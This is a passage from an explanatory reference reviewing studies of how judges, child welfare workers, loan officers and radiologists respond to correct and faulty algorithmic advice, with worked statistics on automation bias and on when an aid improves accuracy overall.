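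Judges' agreement with an algorithm also does not show that they trust it. In Kentucky, agreement rose when the legislature added a recommendation to the same scores. A judge who sees only a score is fully responsible for a lenient decision, but less so when an official recommendation supports it. This may help explain why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in their review that AI decision aids have had modest or no effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, although Kentucky's law had a large effect.

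The Dane County, mid-Atlantic and Kentucky studies all concern tools working as designed, so they do not test whether judges would notice a miscalculated score. Staff on a child maltreatment hotline did notice such scores in a study that Angelova and colleagues cite.

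## Whether loan officers and case workers catch faulty recommendations

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault made a child welfare hotline's tool show wrong risk scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the fault to study whether trained staff follow wrong scores.

### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. From August 2016, workers also saw a score from 1 to 20, which was the highest that any child in the report received from either of two models. One model estimates the chance that the county will place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled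 the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

The fault affected the models' inputs. Some database queries returned zero instead of a higher count, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the score each case should have had. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

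This was a natural experiment, in which an accident varies something that researchers could not ethically vary themselves. However, the errors were not random. Incorrect zeros affected scores most for families with long records, so cases with scores that were too low differed from other cases with the same displayed score.

The researchers excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate, which left 11,802 reports. The table shows how often workers sent cases for investigation.

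| Cases | Sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |

Workers therefore investigated many cases that the tool had mistakenly scored as safer. The social workers who then visited these families often agreed that there was a problem. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

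Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these cases about as often as others with the same displayed score. They also investigated 57% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with about 45% of all cases, although some of this difference may reflect real risk. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) later analysed the same fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found a slight automation bias in cases that needed a supervisor's approval to close, but concluded that workers overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

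The difference may arise because a score that is too low conflicts with something in the file, such as an earlier investigation. When a score is too high, the file may simply contain nothing to explain it, and the worker can't easily rule out that the tool has found something they missed. But not all professionals show this pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to follow ones for violent offences that were too low.

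### Noticing an error or giving the score little weight

The hotline workers had good information for checking a score. They heard the call and could look up the family in the county's data system, which still held the correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether workers hired later would do as well.

Workers could correct for a wrong score without noticing that it was wrong. Suppose a worker always gives the score and their own reading of the file equal weight. If two families have the same displayed score of 12 but one has a much more worrying history, the worker is more likely to investigate that family, even if they never suspect an error. To show that workers recognized errors, researchers would need evidence that workers gave wrong scores less weight than correct ones.

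Workers investigated cases that should have been labelled mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, so the score seems to have had little influence when it was badly wrong. Yet workers did not ignore the tool in general. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Workers may have recognized the bad scores, or they may have learned from other scores which family histories signal high risk, as Noti and Chen's participants did.

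Case workers elsewhere have discounted scores because they disagreed with them. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports, some with a risk score in view. The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but discounted middling ones and those that conflicted with their own assessment. They explained such conflicts by saying the tool relied too heavily on the past and lacked context. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score.

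A team that sets aside every score it disagrees with will also reject correct scores that could have alerted it to a danger it had overlooked. The Allegheny workers seem to have partly avoided this, because their decisions followed the correct scores more closely after they began using the tool. The share of investigations in which social workers opened a new case also rose from 18% to 21%.

### Fair and discriminatory advice in lending and hiring

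A model can also work as designed and still give discriminatory advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professionals resist such advice. The experiment, run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, included 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The profiles gave gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had got right or how much the applicant had repaid.

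The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to see advice from a "fair" model and 477 to see advice from a "generic" one. The generic model used gender and nationality, which the fair model left out, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Professionals who saw the generic model's advice were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also saw its grade for each characteristic, such as two plus signs for being male or two minus signs for being female.

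Professionals followed the two models about equally often, but neither very much. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest possible gap, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Afterwards, they rated the two models as equally fair.

The next table shows the average result for the applicants whom the professionals chose and for those whom the model recommended.

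| Professionals and advice | Chosen applicants | Recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, no advice | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Bankers, generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Bankers, fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Personnel staff, no advice | 59.1 correct sums | – |
| Personnel staff, generic model | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Personnel staff, fair model | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than chance, and advice did not improve their results. The models probably did better than they would have with new applicants, because the researchers had trained them on the same applicants whom the professionals judged. Even so, the professionals would have earned more by following the models' advice.

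The experiment is a weak test of whether people can resist a discriminatory model in particular. Professionals barely followed either model, so their responses to the two could not differ much. The generic model's recommendations were also more profitable, so someone who rejected them on principle could expect to earn less. The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and found that these professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms.

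### How the professionals' own preferences affected their choices

Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans on average, although bankers showed no significant preference by gender or nationality. Professionals in general were also less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. The fair model removed the preference for women, but German professionals remained biased against Italians even though the model ignored nationality.

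The generic model made professionals less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on gender is less clear. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The results chapter of the full report instead describes the overall effect as less discrimination against men, with a reversal among male professionals.

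Before making any choices, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences predicted their choices about equally well whether they had advice from the fair model, advice from the generic model or no advice. Gaudeul and colleagues had considered whether even a fair model might help people discriminate more precisely, by giving them a baseline to adjust, but they found no sign of this. People could still act on their own biases by overriding a model's advice.

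### Errors visible in one case and errors visible only across many

The errors the hotline workers faced were easier to see than those the professionals in the European experiment faced. A wrong score for one family can conflict with the facts in that family's file, so a worker who reads the file has a chance to catch it. A bias against a group may not conflict with any fact about an individual applicant.

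Suppose a credit model recommends approval for 60% of men and 50% of equally creditworthy women. Out of 100 women, it refuses ten more than it would if it treated them like the men. But it refuses 50 in all, and each refusal comes with a plausible reason, such as a low income or a short credit history. A loan officer who reads any one of these files can't tell whether the applicant is among the ten. By the same standards as in the earlier bail calculation, detecting the gap would take about

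2.8² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

applicants of each sex, all equally creditworthy. A bank can compile such a sample from its records, but an officer who remembers last week's files can't.

This explains only part of the European result. Participants could see the grades for gender and nationality in every pair, so they did not have to infer that the generic model used them. But they could not tell from one pair whether the woman deserved a lower grade, or whether their own 12 choices leaned towards one group. If an employer forbids any use of gender, a display like this makes a violation visible in a single case. The professionals had no such rule, and in interviews participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuously monitoring the outcomes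 of AI-assisted decisions, which can reveal a pattern that no individual decision shows.

The Allegheny fault produced wrong scores in individual cases, and workers could correct for these without discovering that the database was returning zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault itself if the tool had displayed its inputs, but warn that workers might then have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

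People can also reduce a disparity without noticing it. Fogliato and colleagues found that racial and socioeconomic disparities in the hotline workers' decisions were substantially smaller than they would have been under the algorithm alone. The results indicate that this was because workers considered things other than the score. Introducing the tool did not change the existing disparities in workers' decisions.

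### Lenders who can adjust a credit model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether lenders do better when they can adjust a credit model. The trial involved 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit, using a platform that showed them a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave half of the companies a slider for adjusting these to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other companies saw the same recommendations without a slider, though they could still lend more or less than the model advised.

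After the slider became available, departures from the recommended limits grew 18% more among companies that had it than among those that did not. The companies with the slider also saw greater improvements in their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores. The improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts, for which the model had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference for other private firms or for public ones. This fits the idea that people improve decisions when they know facts that the model lacks. The laypeople in Green and Chen's loan experiment, by contrast, had only a short profile to work from.

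When several lenders were competing for a customer, companies with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more future sales. Some of their departures from the model may therefore have been deliberate business decisions rather than mistakes about who would pay. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board, and the trial was too short to measure long-term effects.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a newer field experiment that looked more directly at whether people disagree with a model when they should. Human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

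Wang and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more successfully when its output was inconsistent. For example, it might recommend refusing a loan but show reasons that mostly favour the applicant. Evaluators can spot this error in a single case, without knowing how the loan will turn out. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing the algorithm's reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more accurate. They rejected fewer good borrowers, without a significant rise in approvals of people who later defaulted.

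In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report similar results from a field experiment at an Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. This suggests that people can sometimes correct for bias when they have enough detail to reconsider a case. The two papers share two authors and have similar designs, so they may not be independent evidence.

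### When loan officers add value and when they lose it

Loan officers at a small-business lender in China can gather more information than the European bankers could. An AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what they would have earned on the AI's terms. On average, the officers' changes increased profit.

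Officers added more value when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same hometown as the borrower or had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. They also added less at busy times and around national holidays, which the researchers treat as signs of mental fatigue.

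The individual effects were small. The officers' contribution, measured as a share of the money lent, had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Using soft information was associated with an increase in that contribution of about 0.2 to 0.45 points (3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation), and the measures of algorithm aversion and fatigue were associated with decreases of about 0.2 to 1.4 points.

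One measure of algorithm aversion was whether an officer asked for financial facts that the AI had already processed. Officers who did so tended to contribute less to profit. They may have given those facts too much weight, much as Green and Chen's participants seem to have counted prior convictions twice.

This study is observational and covers only approved loans, so the selective labels problem applies too. The average leaves out every applicant whom the AI recommended but an officer refused. In July 2024, the lender began giving explicit weight to the quality of approved loans when it evaluated officers. Afterwards, soft information helped more and personal ties did less harm, but the losses associated with algorithm aversion and fatigue grew.

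Loan officers do not always have useful information that an algorithm lacks. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in car lending that compared human underwriters with an algorithm that made the decisions itself. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex and risky ones. A lender that sends its hardest applications to a person for review may therefore be choosing the cases where people do worst, unless the reviewer can learn something that is not in the file.

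## What wrong advice does to radiologists' diagnoses

In experiments, radiologists follow a lot of wrong advice, even though we might expect it to do less damage in radiology than in bail or lending because the evidence against it is usually on the screen. It is harder to say how many of their errors the advice causes, because two of the main experiments left out the comparison needed to measure this.

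### Chest X-rays with advice from an AI or a colleague

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them. Every participant diagnosed the same eight patients, each from an X-ray, a short medical history and advice consisting of some findings and a main diagnosis. They could enlarge the X-ray and adjust its contrast.

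Each participant received accurate advice on six cases, chosen at random, and inaccurate advice on two. The inaccurate advice was plausible and included findings that would support the wrong diagnosis. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the other half that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as having a record "on par with experts in the field".

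Participants could accept the advised diagnosis, accept it with a slight modification, or reject it and enter another. Gaube and colleagues counted accepting accurate advice and rejecting inaccurate advice as correct. "Accuracy" with wrong advice therefore means the share of wrong advice that physicians rejected, even if the diagnosis they entered instead was also wrong.

The paper says that radiologists performed 40.10% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 37.53% better. These figures must be percentage points. Of the radiologists, 28.3% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 44.2% rejected one, so on average they rejected

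28.3% + 44.2% / 2 = 50.4%.

The table treats the 40.1% increase as percentage points, which puts accuracy with accurate advice at 90.5%. If the increase were relative, accuracy would be only 71%, and more than a quarter of radiologists would probably have got half or fewer of their eight cases right, but only 2.9% did.

| Group | Correct with accurate advice | Correct with wrong advice | Followed both pieces of wrong advice | Rejected both |
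|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90.5% | 50.4% | 27.5% | 28.3% |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 75.3% | 37.8% | 41.7% | 17.3% |

Chance alone would produce almost the same pattern as the last two columns, so they don't show that some physicians are gullible and others immune. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would follow both pieces and 25% would reject both. The same calculation for the other physicians predicts that 39% would follow both and 14% would reject both. Gaube and colleagues also found that none of the characteristics they measured, including years of practice and attitude to AI, significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. A hospital would need to test each physician on many more than two pieces of wrong advice to find out who is unusually easy to mislead.

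### The label and the cases

Labeling the advice as coming from an AI rather than a colleague made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points. Radiologists did show algorithm aversion in their ratings, scoring the "AI" advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. The other physicians rated the two sources about equally.

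This suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is a readiness to accept advice from any source that seems competent. Software may still make the problem worse because it can give advice earlier. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas an aid may show its answer at the start. The physician may then look for features that confirm the answer instead of searching the whole image.

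Participants could tell to some extent when advice was wrong. Radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than accurate advice, and the other physicians rated it about 0.4 points lower. Both groups also felt more confident about their correct diagnoses than about their incorrect ones, unlike the laypeople in Green and Chen's experiments, whose confidence did not track their performance. However, physicians were also more confident when they thought the advice was good, and three-quarters of the advice was right, so their confidence may reflect agreement with the advice more than skill.

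The effect of wrong advice varied from case to case. In one case, physicians did fairly well whichever advice they got. Another was hard even with accurate advice, possibly because overlapping ribs in the X-ray looked like a nodule. The gap in performance between physicians given accurate advice and those given wrong advice was especially large in two cases that tested known blind spots (the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs). Gaube and colleagues say that, with the viewer's contrast and magnifying tools, participants should have found diagnoses such as a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest), air around the top of a lung and a broken rib.

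Wrong advice therefore seems to do the most harm when the evidence against it is somewhere people have to remember to check. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County likewise did worse when nothing in a family's file clearly contradicted the score.

The physicians may have been less careful than they would be at work. The study took 10 to 15 minutes online, the reward was a place in a raffle, and no patient depended on the answers. Most participants were also early in their careers, and more than two-thirds of the radiologists were aged 25 to 34.

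### Mammograms with a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested 27 radiologists on a task with more than one degree of error. Radiologists sort mammograms into categories under a standard called BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. The main categories are:

- 1: nothing abnormal.
- 2: a harmless finding, such as a simple cyst.
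- 3: a finding that is probably harmless, for which the usual advice is another scan in about six months.
- 4: a suspicious finding, which usually calls for a biopsy.
- 5: a finding that is very likely to be cancer.

Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images, and category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed. The category largely determines what happens next, even though it is not a diagnosis. Moving a harmless finding from 3 to 4 can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and moving a cancer from 4 to 3 can delay treatment by months.

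The radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. According to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), the average work experience was 2.8 years in the inexperienced group, 5.4 in the moderately experienced group and 15.2 in the very experienced group. The table shows how often each group chose the correct category.

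| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards such suggestions, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group. In a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said it was surprising that even the very experienced radiologists did worse.

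The ten correct suggestions at the start probably made the later errors more convincing. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who had watched the chatbot get four answers right were more likely to give up a correct answer of their own. All of Dratsch's radiologists started with the same ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much difference those suggestions made. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment used no working AI product, so it measured responses to supposed AI advice.

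### Why the gaps do not measure harm

Neither experiment reports an unaided baseline. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from wrong advice doing harm and how much from right advice helping. If R is accuracy with right advice, W is accuracy with wrong advice and U is unaided accuracy, then

R − W = (R − U) + (U − W).

The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, a gap of 59.9 points. How much of that gap is help from right advice and how much is harm from wrong advice depends on how well they would have done alone. If they would have rated 60% correctly, right advice raised their accuracy by 19.7 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40.2. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, right advice raised it by 49.7 points and wrong advice lowered it by 10.2.

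The missing baseline also makes it hard to tell how much experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Suppose that, without advice, inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right and very experienced ones 75%. Wrong advice would then have lowered accuracy by 30.2 points in the first group and 29.5 in the second. The very experienced radiologists would still do better with wrong advice, but almost entirely because they started from a higher level.

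Gaube and colleagues left out an unaided group because they wanted to compare two sources of advice, and they argue that checking a diagnosis is a different task from producing one. Their scoring would also make a baseline hard to interpret, because an unaided physician has no advice to reject. They chose at random which cases came with wrong advice, so those cases were no harder on average than the others. This avoids a problem with testing a real model, which tends to make its errors on difficult images, where people may do worse whatever advice they get.

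In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-rays, then saw an AI's verdict and a heat map and could change their answers. The feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong. This widened the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of case by 18.2 points, but only about a quarter of that came from the harm done by wrong feedback. Among students, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6. People who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so the harm might be greater when the advice comes first.

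### How often experts gave up a correct answer

In the pathology experiment described at the start of this reference, each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells before seeing the model's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for a common type of DNA test. Experts followed the model from a correct estimate to a wrong one in 38 of the 560 answers they gave with its help (7%), and from a wrong estimate to a correct one in another 29.

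On this yes-or-no question, switching to the model's side did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the model. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the model. A model can improve most estimates a little while still moving some to the wrong side of the cutoff between yes and no.

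The 7% is much smaller than the gaps in the other two experiments, partly because it is a share of all aided answers, including those where the model was right. If the model was on the wrong side of 25% for four of the 20 images, it gave wrong advice for 112 of the 560 answers, and the 38 switches would be 34% of those. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other areas of medicine. A low rate of this kind can mean that people resist wrong advice or that they receive little of it.

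In *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly moved 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists made their own assessment before seeing the AI's, they abandoned a correct assessment in 61 of 180 altered cases (33.9%), or about 10% of all cases read in that order. When the AI's recommendation came first, radiologists followed it in 36.1% of altered cases.

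### How experts combined their estimate with the model's

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight the experts gave to their own earlier estimate and to the model's. Overall, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44. When the model was closer to the truth than the expert had been, the model's weight was 0.74, and when it was further away, its weight was 0.30. This looks like calibrated reliance, though the experts could not ignore bad advice completely. For advice that was worse than the expert's own estimate, the fitted formula was

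final estimate = 2.23 + 0.64 × own estimate + 0.30 × model's estimate.

Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells, the expert's own estimate is also 20%, and the model's estimate is 50%. The formula gives a final estimate of 2.23 + 12.8 + 15 = 30%. The expert has moved only a third of the way towards the model's estimate, but the sample now seems to contain enough tumour cells for the DNA test. If it actually contains too few, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment.

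The experts may be less able to tell good advice from bad than these weights suggest. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same answer. An expert whose first estimate was badly off would probably have come closer the second time even without help, and if the model was near the truth, the expert would appear to have followed it. For the same reason, some of the 38 harmful switches may have been ordinary variation in estimates near 25%. A second unaided reading would have shown how often experts switch without advice.

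For half of the images in each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image. They made 19 harmful switches with the time limit and the same number without it, but the average error in those answers was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without. These counts are small, but across all the images the experts also relied significantly more on the model under the time limit. Those with more years of practice relied on it less.

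### The same scans with and without wrong advice

Three experiments in radiology had the same people read the same images with and without an AI.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists which of 90 patients needed a CT scan after a chest X-ray. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the X-rays once without AI results and then three times with AI results that the researchers had made up. Eight of these results were false alarms and four missed a cancer. The three sessions used the same results but presented them differently. The analysis covers five radiologists and leaves out a sixth because they suspected the study's real purpose.

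In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used the output of a commercial AI product instead of invented results. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with the AI. The researchers chose the set to include 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whose images it had marked.

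In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The radiologists read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart. In each session they used the AI for some scans but not others, so practice could not favour either condition. Ten of the scans contained a false mark.

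The next table covers only cases where the AI was wrong. For the study by Kim and colleagues, it shows how often radiologists gave a rating of "certainly clear" to the artery that the AI had falsely marked.

| Experiment and error | Correct alone | Correct with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein: AI missed a cancer | 97.3% | 67.0–79.3% |
| Bernstein: AI gave a false alarm | 48.6% | 14.0–19.5% |
| Taib: AI missed a cancer | 71% | 39% |
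| Taib: AI gave a false alarm | 21% | 39% |
| Kim: false mark, inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Kim: false mark, moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Kim: false mark, very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In most rows, wrong advice lowered radiologists' accuracy by about 15 to 40 points. That is less than the drop of nearly 60 points among Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists, but it would still affect many patients. The figures are rough, since Bernstein's result for missed cancers comes from only 20 readings per session (five radiologists and four cancers).

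Bernstein's results also show why radiologists' errors with AI should be compared with their errors without it. In the false-alarm cases, radiologists ordered an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with it, an increase of about 29 to 35 percentage points. In the cases where the AI missed a cancer, radiologists had made almost no errors alone, so nearly all of their errors came after the AI's wrong result.

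### Missed cancers and false alarms

The readers in Taib's experiment did better with false prompts than without them. One normal mammogram, described in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), had three false prompts with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the AI, but only two did with it. A score of 35 may have reassured readers who had thought the mammogram more suspicious than that. The radiologists in Bernstein's study saw no score, only the word "abnormal" and, in one session, a box around the supposedly suspicious area.

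Taib's readers may instead have become less willing to call women back in the second round. Fewer recalls would mean more missed cancers and fewer false alarms, which is what happened on these cases. All ten readers did the unaided round first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from a change in their willingness to recall.

Still, other evidence suggests that when an AI fails to flag something, people using it are more likely to miss it. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older study of mammograms in which separate groups read the images with and without computer prompts. For cancers that the computer had failed to mark, readers without prompts identified cancer 46% of the time, compared with 21% for readers with prompts. Such misses are omission errors, like those in Skitka's flight simulations.

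One possible reason comes from eye-tracking. When Taib's readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they read alone. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched with less effort when the AI had not highlighted the right area. But the difference is only about 6%, which seems too small to explain the 32-point fall in accuracy by itself. Readers may also have seen a tumour, noticed that the AI had not marked it, and decided it was harmless.

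### Whether experience protects

Kim's experiment gives better evidence than Dratsch's that experience protects against false marks, because it also measured how the radiologists did without the AI. On the arteries that the AI falsely marked, all three groups did about equally well alone. When they saw the marks, the inexperienced radiologists changed many of their ratings, while the very experienced radiologists' ratings didn't change overall. But each group had only three people, and the inexperienced ones had a year or less of training in radiology.

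Among Pesapane's six radiologists, the gap between the less and more experienced was smaller. When the AI's altered recommendation came first, the least experienced pair followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years in practice and still missed many more cancers when the AI missed them. Experience may help more when the AI marks a spot that isn't cancer, because the radiologist can examine that spot and dismiss it. When the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist has to keep searching an image with no mark on it.

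### Correct ratings and wrong treatment

A radiologist can read an image correctly and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents chose a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. When the estimate was wrong but residents chose the correct category, they still changed the plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Residents chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

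Green and Chen suspected something similar in bail and lending, where a score may change how people act on a risk as well as how they estimate it. Among radiologists, fear of blame may be one cause. Two of the nine in Kim's experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that the doctors who order the scans become uneasy when they hear about a mark, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Albright found the opposite in Kentucky, where an official recommendation seems to have made it safer for judges to be lenient.

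### How common these errors would be in a hospital

All of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a hospital would accept from a product, so their error rates do not apply directly to everyday practice. But the number of AI errors a radiologist sees also depends on how rare the disease is. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, according to Kim and colleagues. Suppose an AI marks 95% of scans with an aneurysm and 5% of scans without one. In scans of 1,000 people, it would correctly mark 19 of the 20 with an aneurysm and wrongly mark 49 of the 980 without one.

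In this example, 49 of the 68 marked scans would be false alarms, a higher share than in any of the experiments, so the radiologist would get regular practice in dismissing false marks. Only one of the 932 unmarked scans would contain an aneurysm, so a radiologist who stopped checking unmarked scans carefully might not learn of a mistake for years.

That rarity also gives radiologists a reason to trust an AI when it flags nothing, and they would usually be right to. This trust is more dangerous if the AI gets worse without anyone noticing. In an editorial on Taib's study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a decline after a software update. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

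## Whether AI help makes radiologists more accurate overall

An aid that misleads radiologists in some cases can still make them more accurate overall, if it is right often enough. Suppose right advice raises accuracy by g percentage points, wrong advice lowers it by h points, and the aid is right in a share p of cases. The average change in accuracy is

p × g − (1 − p) × h,

which is above zero only when

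p > h / (g + h).

If right advice raises radiologists' accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40, an aid improves accuracy overall only when it is right in more than 80% of cases. An aid that is right in 90% of cases raises accuracy by 5 points, while one that is right in 70% lowers it by 5. Experiments that deliberately included a lot of wrong advice therefore can't show whether a hospital should buy an aid.

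The break-even point differs greatly between settings. In the X-ray experiment described earlier, where people answered first and then saw an AI's answer, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. That AI had to be right only 26% of the time to do more good than harm.

It makes sense to apply the rule separately to patients with and without the disease. Fewer than one in a hundred women who attend breast screening have cancer, so an aid that never marked anything would be right more than 99% of the time while helping nobody. Among women with cancer, if g is 10 and h is 40, an aid that marks 85% of tumours raises the share that radiologists find by 2.5 percentage points, while one that marks 75% lowers it by the same amount.

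### What an ideal reader would do with the AI's estimate

Bayes' rule gives the best possible way to combine two pieces of evidence. It works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Suppose 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is odds of 0.25. After looking at the X-ray, a radiologist working alone estimates 60%, or odds of 1.5, so the radiologist's evidence multiplies the initial odds by 6. The AI alone estimates 70%, or odds of 2.33, so its evidence multiplies the initial odds by 9.33.

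If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both multiplications apply:

0.25 × 6 × 9.33 = 14,

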